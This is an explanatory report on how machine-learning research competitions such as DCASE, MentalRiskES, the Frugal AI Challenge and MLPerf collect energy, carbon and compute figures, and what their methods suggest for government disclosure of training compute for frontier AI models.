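# From energy reports in research competitions to training compute disclosure for frontier AI models

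## What energy, carbon and training compute reports measure

In a machine learning research competition, often called a shared task, many teams work on the same problem. The organisers give every team the same data, each team builds a system and submits its answers, and the organisers score the answers by the same method and rank the systems. A few competitions also ask each team for an energy report, which states how much electricity its system used and often the resulting emissions. In one such competition, MentalRiskES, sixteen teams looked for signs of eating disorders and depression in Spanish Telegram messages in 2023. *Environmental Impact Measurement in the MentalRiskES Evaluation Campaign* (Mármol-Romero, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the teams submitted running time, energy and emissions with every round of predictions.

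A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Its developer, the organisation that trains it, is usually a company with tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Unlike in a research competition, no organiser sets the task and no other team runs the same job. The developer doesn't disclose most details of the data, method and hardware, so outsiders rely on estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which the company xAI released in 2025, used 310 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million.

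Governments have begun to ask AI developers for similar figures. They mainly want training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and energy is a lower priority. Research competitions already have a routine for collecting resource figures from many parties at once, so they are an obvious place to look for a method. Whether that routine would work for governments depends first on what the figures measure.

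### From chips and hours to emissions

One kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy that a device drawing 1,000 watts uses in an hour. It is roughly one washing-machine cycle, according to Challenge Data's *Frugal AI Guide*, which comes from a French platform for machine-learning competitions. To get the energy of a training job, one multiplies the power that the hardware draws by the time it runs. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, wrote the calculation in a form that later tools took over:

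energy (kWh) = 1.58 × hours × (processor power + memory power + number of GPUs × power per GPU) ÷ 1,000

GPUs are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, and each power figure is an average in watts over the job. The factor 1.58 accounts for data-centre overhead. It is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity a data centre draws divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Most of the rest goes to cooling. Strubell and colleagues used the 2018 world average of 1.58, so they added 0.58 kWh of overhead for every kWh of computing.

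Strubell and colleagues estimated the carbon footprint of training the larger version of the original Transformer, a 2017 translation system whose design most language models still follow. The model trained for 84 hours on eight GPUs. The hardware drew about 1,515 watts, so it used 127 kWh, and overhead raises that to 201 kWh. Multiplying this by the carbon intensity of the electricity, which is the emissions per kWh, gives the carbon footprint. This is the greenhouse gases that an activity causes, expressed as the equivalent mass of carbon dioxide (CO2e). At the American average carbon intensity they used, the 201 kWh come to 192 pounds of CO2e, or 87 kg.

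Carbon intensity varies widely with the power source. Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, give 820 g of CO2e per kWh for coal and 24 g for hydroelectricity. National averages fall between these, and Challenge Data lists 44 g for France and 384 g for the United States in 2024. A job that uses 10 kWh therefore emits about 0.44 kg in France and 3.8 kg in the United States, almost nine times as much for the same computation.

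Even within one country, the carbon intensity of electricity depends on how it is calculated. The guide takes its figure of 44 g per kWh for France from Our World in Data's *Lifecycle carbon intensity of electricity generation*, which includes emissions from building power stations and supplying their fuel. For the same country and year, Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025* gives 31.1 g for the power France generated and 33.5 g for the power it consumed, including imports. RTE, the French grid operator, reports 29.0 g for 2025 over the life cycle, but only 19.6 g counting just direct emissions from power stations. The figure also varies by hour. In 2025 it was below 15 g almost half the time and peaked at 58 g. Using annual averages alone, a team could in good faith report emissions of anywhere from 0.2 to 0.44 kg for 10 kWh used in France.

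Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 million kWh of electricity and emitted about 150,000 tons of CO2e, which implies that the electricity was somewhat more carbon-intensive than the American average. The same amount of electricity would have produced about 14,000 tons at the carbon intensity the guide gives for France. A regulator who saw only the two carbon figures might think they came from models of very different sizes.

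### Counting the arithmetic itself

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication of two decimal numbers. A multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in a neural network, counts as two. The measure does not account for differences in power stations, cooling or chips. Many writers use a nearly identical abbreviation, FLOPS, for operations per second, which is a speed. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest run it knew of as of mid-2026, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

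The energy needed to reach this count depends partly on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. A chip that can do 1,000 trillion operations per second but averages 400 trillion during a run has a utilisation of 40%. The other 60% is lost while the chip waits for data, memory or other chips, and the chip still draws power while it waits. Two developers can therefore use the same amount of energy but different amounts of training compute if one has newer chips or keeps its chips busier.

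An energy figure is a good guide to compute only when the reader knows what kind of model ran on what hardware. Epoch AI's energy and compute estimates for Grok 4 imply roughly 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP per kWh, but that ratio may not hold for other systems. Henderson and colleagues ran a set of trained image classifiers 50,000 times each and recorded both operations and energy. Across different designs, the number of operations accounted for only about 8% of the variation in energy. Within a single family of designs, where the models differ in size but use the same kinds of operation, it accounted for 99.9%. These were small models and the test covered their use, not their training, so the 8% should not be applied to frontier runs, but the need to know the model and hardware still applies. Competition teams usually state their hardware and describe their system, while frontier developers often do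 neither in public.

All three quantities also depend on what counts as "training", which can mean the last successful run or everything that led up to it. Strubell and colleagues found that the logs of one research project recorded 4,789 jobs over 172 days, totaling almost 240,000 GPU-hours, while training a single copy of the resulting model took 120 GPU-hours. The same gap exists at a larger scale in companies. Epoch AI estimated that most of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into research and experiments rather than final training runs. The MentalRiskES reports cover the energy used to make predictions, at most about 0.014 kWh per round, and leave out training.

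### Why anyone wants the figures

People who worry about the environment want to know the carbon footprint because, of the quantities reported, only emissions affect the climate. Data centres of all kinds cause less than 1% of the world's CO2 emissions, according to an International Energy Agency report that Epoch AI cites, though the power that AI data centres need has been roughly doubling every year.

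Researchers who compare methods need a measure that stays the same across laboratories, dates and machines. In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) looked for one and rejected carbon because it depends on the local grid. Electricity use does not depend on the grid, but it does depend on the hardware, so newer chips can make a method look more efficient than it is. Running time also depends on the hardware, and the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) is a poor guide to how much computation the model does. They settled on the number of floating-point operations. Competition organizers have nonetheless tended to ask for energy, probably because it is easier to measure. Many chips report their own power draw, and free software can log it, whereas in 2019 no software package for counting operations covered all the components of modern models.

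Training compute is also a rough sign of a model's capability. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a developer must plan the amount before the run starts, so the figure is available before anyone can test the result. The sign is rough because better data and methods get more out of the same computation, and because returns diminish. Schwartz and colleagues describe a relation between model size and performance that is at best logarithmic, in which each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the size of the model. Only large ratios in compute therefore indicate much about capability, but frontier developers do increase compute by large ratios. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

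The accuracy a report needs therefore depends on its use. A figure that is 20% too low matters little for judging capability. But some laws impose duties on developers whose models exceed a threshold of training compute, and the same error can make a model just above the threshold appear exempt. More and more models will come near such thresholds. Epoch AI lists Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, and projected from past trends that there would be around thirty by the start of 2027.

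### How the reporting habit began

Energy reporting in machine learning is recent, and it began with researchers criticising their own field. Strubell and colleagues published their estimates in June 2019 and asked authors to report training time and computing resources, if possible in a unit that did not depend on hardware. *Green AI* followed a month later with a sample of 60 conference papers, in which efficiency got little attention. At one leading language-technology conference, 90% of the sampled papers aimed at better accuracy and only 10% argued for a gain in efficiency. That November, *Energy Usage Reports* (Lottick, Susai and colleagues, 2019) introduced software that wrote energy reports automatically. The paper presented the software as part of algorithmic accountability, the idea that people who build algorithms should answer for their effects.

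Henderson and colleagues then measured how common such reporting was. Of 100 papers drawn at random from NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine-learning conference, 45 gave some running time, 46 named the hardware, one measured energy and none gave carbon emissions. They thought collecting the numbers was too much trouble for researchers, so they built a tool that logged power draw and grid data after a few extra lines of code. They also proposed public rankings by energy use, to reward researchers for real reductions. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), most of them Google staff, recommended in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that papers state emissions so that researchers would compete on more than the quality of their models.

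*Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (Castaño, 2023) examined the largest public library of shared models and found that the proportion of models with reported emissions had stalled, even though the reporting tools were by then free and several years old. Competitions are interesting in good part because an organiser can make the report a condition of entry instead of relying on each author's goodwill.

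### Who sees the figure

A developer can disclose a figure to the public, a regulator or an auditor. If the developer publishes it, rivals may learn from it how the developer works, and critics can compare it with other public facts but rarely see the records behind it. A regulator has legal powers and can keep the figure confidential, compare it with other developers' submissions and demand more information. One example is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose AI models. An auditor is an independent examiner who checks the underlying records and may then release only a conclusion, for instance that the figure is sound or that the training run stayed below a threshold. The public then learns less about the model and has to trust the auditor.

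Competitions combine these roles. In MentalRiskES, each team measured its figures on its own machines and sent them to the organisers, who published them team by team. Nobody audited the figures, and Mármol-Romero and colleagues write that they could not guarantee the values participants had reported. This weakness was tolerable for their purposes. A low number earned some credit, because they wanted to recognise systems that manage with few resources, but teams were ranked on the quality of their predictions and no team faced a legal duty if its number was high.

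A frontier developer may have a lot at stake in the figure it reports, and there is no organiser who knows the task well enough to notice if the figure looks wrong. Some competition practices, such as fixing the unit and the list of things to report, should help whatever the participants' motives. Others may work only because participants have little reason to mislead, and the question is which ones.

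## How research competitions collect energy reports

Competition organisers can get energy figures by asking each team to measure its own system or by running the systems themselves. They can also let teams take the measurements but prescribe the meter and check the records. Or they can lend every team a computer, in which case the computer's operator already knows how much each team used. Competitions have tried all four methods, and they differ considerably in how they treat a missing or wrong figure.

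### Self-reports in the DCASE challenge

DCASE, short for Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events, is a yearly set of machine listening competitions. From 2022 to 2024, teams in its Task 4 built systems that recognise household sounds, such as a barking dog or a ringing alarm, and mark when each one starts and stops.

The organisers of DCASE Task 4 first asked teams for energy figures in 2022, and reporting was voluntary. Ronchini, Cornell and colleagues (2022), in *Description and Analysis of Novelties Introduced in DCASE Task 4 2022*, call it a pilot, because nobody had fully investigated how reliable the measuring software, CodeCarbon, was on different computers. CodeCarbon is a free package that estimates the electricity a computer's processor, GPU and memory use while a program runs. Teams ran it on their own machines and submitted the kilowatt-hours for training and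 for testing. They also measured a ready-made baseline system from the organisers, so that the organisers could allow for differences in hardware.

Ronchini and colleagues tried out a score that combined accuracy with energy:

energy-weighted score = detection score × baseline's energy ÷ system's energy

The detection score rises with the share of sounds a system finds correctly. In the organisers' tests, adding a large pre-trained audio model to the baseline raised one detection score from 0.54 to 0.72 but doubled energy use, so the weighted score fell to 0.34. Early results showed that large differences in energy use dominated the weighted score. Teams could also have gained from false reports, since halving the energy they reported would have doubled their weighted score. For the next two years, the organisers ranked teams on detection alone.

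DCASE's *Sound Event Detection with Weak Labels and Synthetic Soundscapes* (2023) made energy reports mandatory. Each team entered its energy figures in a metadata file submitted with its results. It also trained the baseline on its own hardware for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and reported the energy used. This was a reference run, a fixed job that every team runs so that energy figures from different machines can be compared. Each team then counted the multiply-accumulate operations (two FLOP each) that its finished system needed to process ten seconds of audio. The organisers supplied a working example of the energy measurement and a script to check the package before submission. They said they might consider energy when giving awards, but listed no penalty for leaving it out.

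In 2024 the organizers also asked for each component's energy use. Douwes and Serizel (2024) report in *Energy Consumption Trends in Sound Event Detection Systems* that GPUs accounted for 53% of training energy on average, with a range of 27% to 87% across individual systems.

Even this fairly full form does not give training compute. Its operation count covers only the use of the finished system, and for training it records only energy. The energy field may also have been dropped by 2025. Task 4 was by then a different competition, in which teams submitted audio files. DCASE's *Submission* (2025) describes a form that is mostly the same for all tasks, and its example for Task 1 has fields for model size, parameters and multiply-accumulate operations but none for energy.

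### Missing and unusable reports

Douwes and Serizel, who helped organise the challenge, reviewed three years of submissions and excluded those with missing or incorrect energy and compute data. From 2023 they also checked whether the reference run was usable.

| Year | Energy report | Systems allowed per team | Submissions | With usable energy and compute data | With a usable reference run too |
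|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | voluntary | 4 | 101 | 60 (59%) | not counted |
| 2023 | mandatory | 8 | 84 | 64 (76%) | 60 (71%) |
| 2024 | mandatory | 4 | 42 | 35 (83%) | 30 (71%) |

Even in the year when reporting was voluntary, the share of usable energy reports was higher than the one paper in a hundred that Henderson and colleagues found measuring energy. The share rose further once reporting was mandatory, but the organisers were also asking for more by then, so the years aren't strictly comparable.

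Still, 20 submissions in 2023 and 7 in 2024 lacked usable data even though reporting was mandatory. Their teams had little reason to conceal anything, because energy didn't count towards the ranking and the typical system took only a few kilowatt-hours to train. The most likely causes are simple mistakes, such as forgetting to start the software before a long training run or filling in a field wrongly. Another four submissions in 2023 and five in 2024 didn't meet the further request for a reference run, which left 71% of submissions with both in each year.

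A regulator should expect some losses of this kind from honest developers too, though probably fewer, because a large company can give the job to paid staff. If many reports are missing through carelessness, a developer that would rather not report can pass for a careless one. A simple remedy is to ask developers for the missing information. In its 2025 instructions, DCASE warns participants that organisers may want the metadata file updated after the deadline.

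The number of submissions fell by more than half over the three years. Mandatory energy reporting may have put off a few teams, but the counts can't show whether it did. Douwes and Serizel attribute the drop to a lower limit on entries, which went from eight systems per team in 2023 to four in 2024. That fits the fall between those two years, when the number of submissions also halved. It can't explain the whole fall from 101 in 2022, because the limit that year was also four, according to Ronchini and colleagues. Between 2022 and 2023 the limit doubled, yet submissions fell by 17. The energy report became mandatory in 2023, but the organisers also split the task in two that year and began to require results from three separate trainings of every system, which is much more work than running CodeCarbon.

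### Whether disclosure changed what teams built

The organisers hoped that reporting would make teams more careful with energy. The median energy for training a system rose from 3.7 kWh in 2022 to 4.3 in 2023 and 8.8 in 2024, but teams had also moved to hardware that used more power. The same kind of reference run took 0.030 kWh on the average participant's machine in 2023 and 0.052 in 2024, while on the organisers' own machine it hardly changed. When Douwes and Serizel adjusted for the change in hardware, they found that the median fell from 6.6 kWh in 2023 to 4.4 in 2024.

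Some of that fall probably comes from the limit on entries. Many teams submit ensembles, which use more energy because they combine the outputs of several systems. Ensembles made up 33 of the 60 submissions in the adjusted comparison in 2023 and 13 of 30 in 2024. A team with four entries instead of eight, at least one of which had to be a single system, could submit fewer ensembles.

Energy use did not affect a team's ranking, so a team that wanted to win had good reason to use an ensemble, even when a small gain in score took much more energy. The best ensemble of 2024 scored 0.68 for detection and took 25.9 kWh to train, about 22 times as much as the best single system, which scored 0.64 with 1.2 kWh.

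Efficiency improved. The 1.2 kWh system beat the best ensemble of the year before, which had scored 0.62 with 69.1 kWh. Douwes and Serizel also calculated how a cap on training energy for single systems would have changed the best scores. With a cap at the median, about 2 kWh, the best score of 2024 would have stayed at 0.64, whereas a similar cap in 2023 would have lowered the best score from 0.59 to 0.56. With a stricter cap that only a quarter of the systems could meet, the best score would have been lower in 2024 (0.53) than in 2023 (0.55). Few systems in 2024 beat the baseline while using less energy.

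It is hard to credit any of this to disclosure, because no comparable group of teams worked on the same task without reporting energy use, and the data and scoring changed between years. I expect better methods and better pre-trained models would have made some systems more efficient anyway.

 

### A report with every prediction

The MentalRiskES server released the messages in rounds, and the organisers collected a report with each round's predictions. Each report listed the team's hardware and its energy use by processor, GPU and memory. The energy figures were running totals, so the organisers could subtract one round's total from the next to find the energy used in between. Later editions keep the energy fields in every submission.

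This produced a fuller record than DCASE's. Mármol-Romero and colleagues' tables give energy figures for all 22 ranked runs for detecting eating disorders and all 30 for detecting depression. A team's program could send the numbers with each prediction, which is probably easier to get right than filling in a form at the end.

Complete tables can still contain wrong figures. The organisers warned that they couldn't guarantee the reported values, and some entries do look unreliable. The winning run on eating disorders used Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that needs very little computation. The same team also entered two runs based on language models, and it reported 3.29 seconds and 0.000523 kWh per round for all three. The team may have measured the three together, or measured one and copied the result. Either way, readers can't tell how much energy the winning method used.

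Another team's language model came second. Its reported energy use is 0.00000037 kWh per round, or about 1.3 joules, over 11.5 seconds. That is an average of 0.12 watts, far below what an ordinary idle computer draws, so the two figures can hardly describe the same work. Mármol-Romero and colleagues nonetheless mention this system as a sign that good predictions can come with low emissions.

Nothing suggests that either team meant to mislead. Readers can spot the second error only because the organisers asked for time as well as energy. From the energy figure alone, the system would have looked remarkably efficient.

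### The organiser runs the code

The organisers of the Frugal AI Challenge set out to measure energy use themselves. Hugging Face's *Announcing the winners of the Frugal AI Challenge* describes a four-week competition in January 2025, which the company ran with the French ecology ministry, the group Data for Good and the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris. Teams had to detect climate disinformation in text, signs of wildfire in camera images or illegal logging in forest recordings. The last two tasks needed small models that could run in places without an internet connection. The organisers judged the 64 final submissions on energy use and on accuracy with a hidden test set.

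*EURECOM at FrugalAI Challenge* (Peskine, Troncy and Papotti, 2025), the slides of the team that won the text task, includes the evaluation plan. The organisers would benchmark the entries with CodeCarbon on Hugging Face Spaces, which runs code on the company's platform, and they reviewed the submissions manually. Under such a plan, teams don't report their own energy use, so they can't leave the figure blank or enter it wrongly. They could still manipulate the measurement to some extent if the measuring software runs alongside code they wrote.

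Energy use counted towards the result in this competition, and that changed what at least one team entered. Peskine and colleagues tested seven models themselves, and the most accurate classified 75.8% of the texts correctly using 2.79 watt-hours. They won with the least accurate, which classified 70.5% correctly using 0.013 watt-hours, about a 220th of the energy.

An organiser can measure how much energy a finished system uses to make predictions by running it. Hugging Face also lists training energy as a criterion, but to measure that independently, an organiser would have to repeat the training or watch it happen, which is feasible for a small text classifier. The organiser also needs a working copy of the system, which teams in an open contest have little reason to withhold.

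### Metering under audited rules

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Entrants run the same AI tasks on their own machines, mainly to show how fast the machines are. Most entrants are companies, and many sell the hardware they enter. A low power figure helps sell a chip, so unlike a university team in DCASE, these sellers have a motive to understate their power use.

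In 2021, the inference benchmark, which tests trained models in use, added power measurement. AnandTech's *MLPerf Inference v1.0* reported that the measurement was optional and covered the whole system, including memory, storage and power supply. Entrants take the measurement themselves, but they must use a power analyser certified by SPEC, a body that sets standards for computer benchmarks. MLCommons' *Power Measurement* puts the price of a common analyser at around $3,000.

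*MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for measuring power. A second computer, called the director, synchronises its clock with the machine under test, then starts the power analyser and tells the machine to begin the task. A trial run finds the highest current and voltage, so the entrant can set the analyser to a narrower and more accurate range. During the measured run, the director logs the power with time stamps. The run must last at least 60 seconds, so the machine repeats any task that finishes sooner.

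According to *power measurement*, a copy of the inference rules, the entrant must also keep the machine and the analyser unchanged from submission until MLCommons publishes the results, so that an auditor can repeat the test on the same equipment. A result that nobody can replicate is invalid. Entrants with experimental systems must make them available for replication on demand.

Training needs different rules because a training system can fill a large part of a data centre. Tschand and colleagues consider it impractical to attach meters to a cluster with more than 10,000 GPUs, so entrants use the power sensors built into their servers. If a company can't measure each server, it may measure at the unit that distributes power to a group of them, as long as every server in the group is working on the job. It must document how accurate its sensors are and convert its logs to a standard format.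 MLPerf's software then finds the start and end of training in the performance log and adds up every server's power readings between those times to calculate the total energy.

Energy use is harder to report for the network switches that connect the servers. Many switches lack good sensors, and cloud companies often don't want competitors to learn how they lay out their networks. MLPerf therefore accepts an estimate if the entrant explains its method. The organisers gave up some accuracy on this one component, partly to accommodate commercial secrecy.

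The organisers excluded separate storage machines, data preparation and cooling supplied by the building from the measurement. They also left out the multiplier for data-centre overhead (PUE), because it describes the building rather than the AI system and because they saw no practical way to verify the values that many companies would claim.

A review committee then checks that each submission is complete, that its stated accuracy meets the requirements, and that its power figures are plausible for the hardware and task. The committee can ask for more explanation if a method is new. MLCommons publishes the accepted results with their documentation, so competitors can examine them too.

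Few companies have reported power measurements for their training systems. Of the 1,841 power results that Tschand and colleagues analysed, only 12 were for training. The rest were for inference, on systems ranging from data-centre servers to tiny sensors. The largest training system with a power result drew up to 500 kilowatts, but they estimate that some entrants who reported only speed used around 10 megawatts, 20 times as much. Running at a constant 500 kilowatts, the largest measured system would take about 70 years to use as much electricity as Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4.

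Three of the few training submissions adapted the same language model, Llama 2 70B, on systems of different sizes. With 64 times as many chips, training took 93% less time but used 3.8 times as much energy, because more of the chips' work went to communicating with each other and the extra network equipment also drew power. The energy needed for the same training job can therefore vary almost fourfold depending on how many chips a company uses.

 

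Interest in the power option has stayed low, even for inference. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) mentions two power submissions in that round, one from Lenovo and one from GATEOverflow. MLCommons (2026) announced performance results from 24 organisations on 95 systems for the June 2026 training round, but mentioned no power results. A company can skip the power measurement and keep its speed result without penalty. The power results that do appear are therefore likely to come from companies that expected to look good, and careful auditing of those results can't make up for the missing ones.

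The Green500 is an older ranking with a similar mix of entrants. It orders supercomputers by floating-point operations per second per watt on a standard linear algebra problem. Unlike the other rankings here, it combines arithmetic and power in a single figure, which is possible because the benchmark fixes the number of operations. In their comparison of methods, Tschand and colleagues credit the Green500 with physically measuring power on many kinds of machine, but fault it for not capturing how the parts of a machine learning system interact and for not adapting its measurements to systems of very different sizes.

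### The organiser supplies the machines

The Square Kilometre Array Observatory (SKAO), which is building two large radio telescopes, runs competitions to prepare astronomers for the data. In the fourth, teams search simulated observations for sources of polarised radio waves, which carry information about cosmic magnetic fields. Many groups lack the computing power for this work, so the organisers arrange access to it. The website lists 13 partner facilities in several countries.

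Under the rules of SKAO's *Science Data Challenge 4*, teams state their computing needs when they register and must acknowledge their computing facility in publications, but they are not asked for an energy report. The organisers use the stated needs to assign each team to a facility. They spread each team's allocation evenly over the length of the challenge, so a team that starts late has less to use, and they may withdraw resources that a team leaves idle. SKAO plans to score the resulting catalogues on completeness, reliability and accuracy. The challenge had not begun by early September 2026, but it should start soon, according to SKAO's *Science Data Challenges* at that time.

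The organisers could probably get usage figures without asking the teams. To withdraw an idle allocation, someone has to know how much of it a team has used, and computing centres routinely log which jobs ran on which processors and for how long. The centres also have no stake in the teams' scores. However, their logs would miss anything a team ran on its own computers, and the rules don't forbid teams from doing this.

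A newer contest does judge the use of shared machines. In August 2026, SBGrid, a research computing group at Harvard Medical School, announced a tournament for cryo-electron microscopy, which works out the structure of molecules from images of frozen samples. According to SBGrid's *Call to Participate*, about 12 teams will process the same unpublished data in a cloud environment that the organisers set up, using computing credits from Amazon's cloud division. The judges will consider computational cost and efficiency as well as the quality of the structure. Cloud companies meter use to bill for it, so the judges should be able to get the cost from Amazon's records.

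### Energy accounts at climate modelling centres

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) in climate science is a larger case, though it has no winners or prizes. Modelling centres around the world run agreed experiments with their own climate models, often on national supercomputers, so that scientists can compare the results. The data from these models grew more than 600-fold, from 40 terabytes in the project's third phase to over 25 petabytes in the sixth.

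CMIP set up a team to work out how much energy the project uses. According to CMIP's *Energy Consumption and Carbon Footprint Task Team*, each modelling centre receives a spreadsheet for its computing figures and a guide to collecting and calculating them. The survey was due to start in February 2026, during the project's seventh phase. Like DCASE, it relies on self-reports, but the centres vary far more than DCASE participants in their equipment and record-keeping, so the task team has to agree on common definitions and check whether its methods work in different countries. The team also wants to cover storage and data access, which use considerable energy at 25 petabytes.

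Some centres will find this harder than others, and the task team lists data availability as a likely problem. But the centres have little to gain from reporting a low figure, because the survey is meant to find where the project as a whole can save energy, and the plan does not include ranking centres by how much they use.

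## How accurate the energy figures are and how hardware differences are removed

DCASE teams measured their energy use with CodeCarbon, and the Frugal AI organisers chose it for their own tests. CodeCarbon measures part of a computer's power draw, estimates another part and leaves out the rest, so its figures contain an error that can differ between machines. Even with a perfect meter, the same training job would take more energy on some hardware than on others.

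### How CodeCarbon arrives at a figure

CodeCarbon takes readings every 15 seconds by default. According to its *Methodology*, the power figures for the GPU, the main processor and the memory come from different sources.

For Nvidia GPUs, CodeCarbon gets the figure from Nvidia's software library, which reports the readings of a power sensor on the GPU's circuit board. For the main processor, it reads energy counters that Intel and AMD build into their chips. On Linux, this requires permission to read the counters, which an ordinary user of a shared computer may lack. If CodeCarbon can't read the counters, it looks up the processor's thermal design power, roughly the heat it gives off at full load, in a list of more than 2,000 models. It then scales this rating by how busy the processor is, or assumes half of it. For processors missing from the list, it uses the same constant power value.

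CodeCarbon estimates the power used by memory rather than measuring it. Version 2 assumed 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes, while version 3 assumes up to 5 watts per memory module and guesses the number of modules from the total memory. The estimate for a server with 1,024 gigabytes therefore fell from 384 watts to about 40. Over a day, the difference is about 8 kWh, almost as much energy as the median DCASE system of 2024 took to train.

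The old rule may have inflated some DCASE figures. *DCASE 2024 Task 4* (Cornell, Ebbers and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers' baseline took 1.180 kWh to train, of which the GPU used 0.113 kWh. More than 90% of the total therefore came from the processor and memory, and CodeCarbon assumed the memory figure rather than measuring it.

By default, the software counts the energy used by everything running on the machine, including other people's programs. Users can ask it to estimate their own program's share of the processor and memory, but it still counts the whole GPU. It leaves out disks, network traffic and cooling. The developers consider these small for experiments on one computer, but acknowledge that these can matter when a job moves a lot of data or runs on many machines.

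### How large the error is

*Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) checked such estimates against meter readings. Fischer plugged a workstation with one GPU into a simple energy meter, pointed a camera at the display, and used software to read the numbers from the pictures. The study ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for 15 minutes each, in several settings, and averaged three runs of every experiment. It tested CodeCarbon and a simpler method that multiplies the running time by a fixed 300 watts for the GPU.

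CodeCarbon's estimates were consistently 20–30% too low, so a reported 10 kWh would mean between 12.5 and 14.3 kWh at the socket. The fixed estimate was up to 40% too high for small models and up to 40% too low for large ones, since one language model made the workstation draw 534 watts. When Fischer ran the image classifiers on the main processor alone, both methods' errors were more than ten times as large for nearly all models. These errors are in absolute energy, so part of the increase probably comes from the processor needing more energy for the same images.

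Fischer tested only one workstation and measured trained models in use, so the 20–30% may not hold for training or for other machines. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and found that the built-in power sensor can also be off by about 5% either way, or 35 watts on a chip that draws 700. On the A100 and H100, two chips that AI companies have used widely, the sensor measures power only a quarter of the time. Four runs of the same short computation on an A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts. Over a long training run, such sampling errors should mostly even out, unless the program's power use rises and falls in time with the sensor's sampling. The 5% error does not even out, because a sensor that reads low does so throughout the run.

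*The Costs of Reproducibility in Music Separation Research* (2026) deals with the known underestimate by giving a second estimate alongside CodeCarbon's, calculated from the hardware's specifications and a data-centre overhead (PUE) of 1.5. It cites an earlier comparison in which this kind of calculation came closer to power-meter readings than CodeCarbon did. In Fischer's tests, that was true only for some models, because a fixed power figure works best for mid-sized models.

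Others leave the figures as they are. *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026) compares ways of extracting information from documents, and argues that an underestimate of 20–30% leaves its comparisons sound because it affects all measurements alike. This is reasonable for large differences, such as the 22-fold gap between the best ensemble and the best single system in DCASE 2024, but not for small ones, because if two figures are equal but one is 20% too low and the other 30% too low, the true values differ by 14%. The argument is also weaker when some programs run mainly on the CPU and others on the GPU, and the paper acknowledges that the gap between the two kinds is uncertain. In a competition, the error may also differ between teams, because one team's machine may have working energy counters while another's relies on the fallback.

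### The reference run

Differences between machines are a separate problem. Ronchini and Serizel (2023), in *Performance and energy balance*, compared the raw energy figures of DCASE teams from 2022 and 2023 but warned that these differences made it hard to draw firm conclusions. They could not use system size instead, because some systems with 5 million parameters had consumed more energy than others with 100 million. Operation counts showed similar mismatches with energy use.

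The reference run is meant to solve this. The organisers train the baseline for the same ten epochs on their own machine, which has an Nvidia A100, and then adjust each team's training energy:

adjusted energy = reported energy × organisers' baseline energy ÷ team's baseline energy

Suppose a team reports 10 kWh for training its system. The ten epochs of the baseline used 0.058 kWh on the team's machine and 0.029 kWh on the organisers' machine. The team's machine uses twice as much energy for the same work, so the team's adjusted figure is 10 × 0.029 ÷ 0.058 = 5 kWh.

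The formula also removes some of CodeCarbon's error. If the software reads 25% low on a team's machine, the figures for the team's system and the baseline are both 25% too low, and the error cancels. Only the error on the organisers' machine remains, and that is the same for every team. But the errors cancel only if they are proportionally the same for both jobs. In the organisers' measurements, the GPU accounted for less than 10% of the baseline's training energy, against an average of 53% for the systems teams submitted in 2024. If CodeCarbon misestimates the energy used by a machine's memory but measures its GPU correctly, the baseline will have a larger percentage error than the team's system.

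With this adjustment, DCASE's median training energy falls by about a third between 2023 and 2024 instead of doubling. In 2024 the adjustment roughly halved a typical figure, because the average team's machine used nearly twice as much energy for the baseline as the organisers' did. In 2023 the team average was 0.030 kWh, close to the organisers' 0.032, but the standard deviation was 0.020. A team whose machine took only 0.010 kWh had its figure more than tripled. Such increases must have raised the 2023 median from 4.3 to 6.6 kWh, and without them there would have been little or no fall.

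The adjustment made the rise in testing energy smaller but did not reverse it. Douwes and Serizel report that the raw median rose from 0.04 to 0.14 kWh and the adjusted median from 0.05 to 0.07 kWh. Whether DCASE systems became more efficient to train therefore depends heavily on how accurately energy is measured for a run that typically uses about 0.05 kWh.

### One reference model or two

The formula assumes that if one machine needs twice as much energy as another for the baseline, it needs twice as much for every other system too. Douwes and Serizel tested this assumption in *Normalizing energy consumption for hardware-independent evaluation* (2024). They trained 43 neural networks of four types for ten epochs each on four different Nvidia GPUs and recorded each GPU's energy use with CodeCarbon. They could then adjust the figures from one GPU and check how closely they matched those measured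 on another.

Adjusting for hardware differences with a single reference model worked poorly. A low-energy reference network gave good adjustments for other low-energy networks but worse ones for high-energy networks, and a high-energy reference had the opposite problem. This is probably because a small network leaves part of a powerful chip idle, and the idle part still draws power.

A second reference model can make conversion between machines more accurate. Suppose a small job takes 1 kWh on machine A and 3 kWh on machine B, while a large job takes 10 kWh on A and 15 kWh on B. Using only the small job as a reference means multiplying A's figures by three, which predicts 30 kWh for the large job on B, twice the true value. Using both jobs as references gives a straight line through the two points, which predicts that a job that takes 4 kWh on A will take about 7 kWh on B.

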